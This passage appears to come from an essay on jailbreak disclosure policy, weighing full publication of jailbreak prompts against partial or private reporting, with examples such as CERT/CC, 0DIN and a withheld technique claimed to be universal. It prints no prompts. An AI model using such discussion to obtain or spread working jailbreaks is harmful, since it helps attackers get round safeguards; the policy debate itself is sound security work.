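The main argument against publishing a jailbreak prompt is that attackers no longer need most of the skill an attack would otherwise take, as the UK AI Security Institute's ten-minute result showed. They can use the prompt immediately, while a patch takes time.

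Some people compromise by disclosing only part of a jailbreak. CERT/CC explained in general terms how Inception and Time Bandit worked but left out the full prompts. 0DIN, a service that catalogues AI vulnerabilities, publishes a summary of a jailbreak, the models affected and their test scores, but keeps the full prompts and variants for its customers. He and Li (2026) were more open. In *For Research Purpose Only*, they released the code for a new attack while they were still coordinating countermeasures with the companies. In July 2026, the researcher known as Pliny withheld a technique claimed to be universal, which keeps novices from copying it but means the public can't check the claim.

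Whether to publish a jailbreak or report it privately should probably depend on how much harm it could do. The benefits of open testing may well outweigh the risk for a technique that unlocks little of value, but it's hard to see what publishing a prompt that unlocks help with biological weapons would add to a private report. Peng and colleagues showed in their experiments that a company can train a useful classifier from a single example, so it doesn't need the prompt to be public.

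Public pressure requires someone independent to hold the prompts, rerun them on each new snapshot and publish the results, but it doesn't require publishing the prompts. CERT/CC or a similar body could have done this with Inception from April 2025, and Anthropic's users wouldn't have had to rely on the finder's own retest more than a year later.
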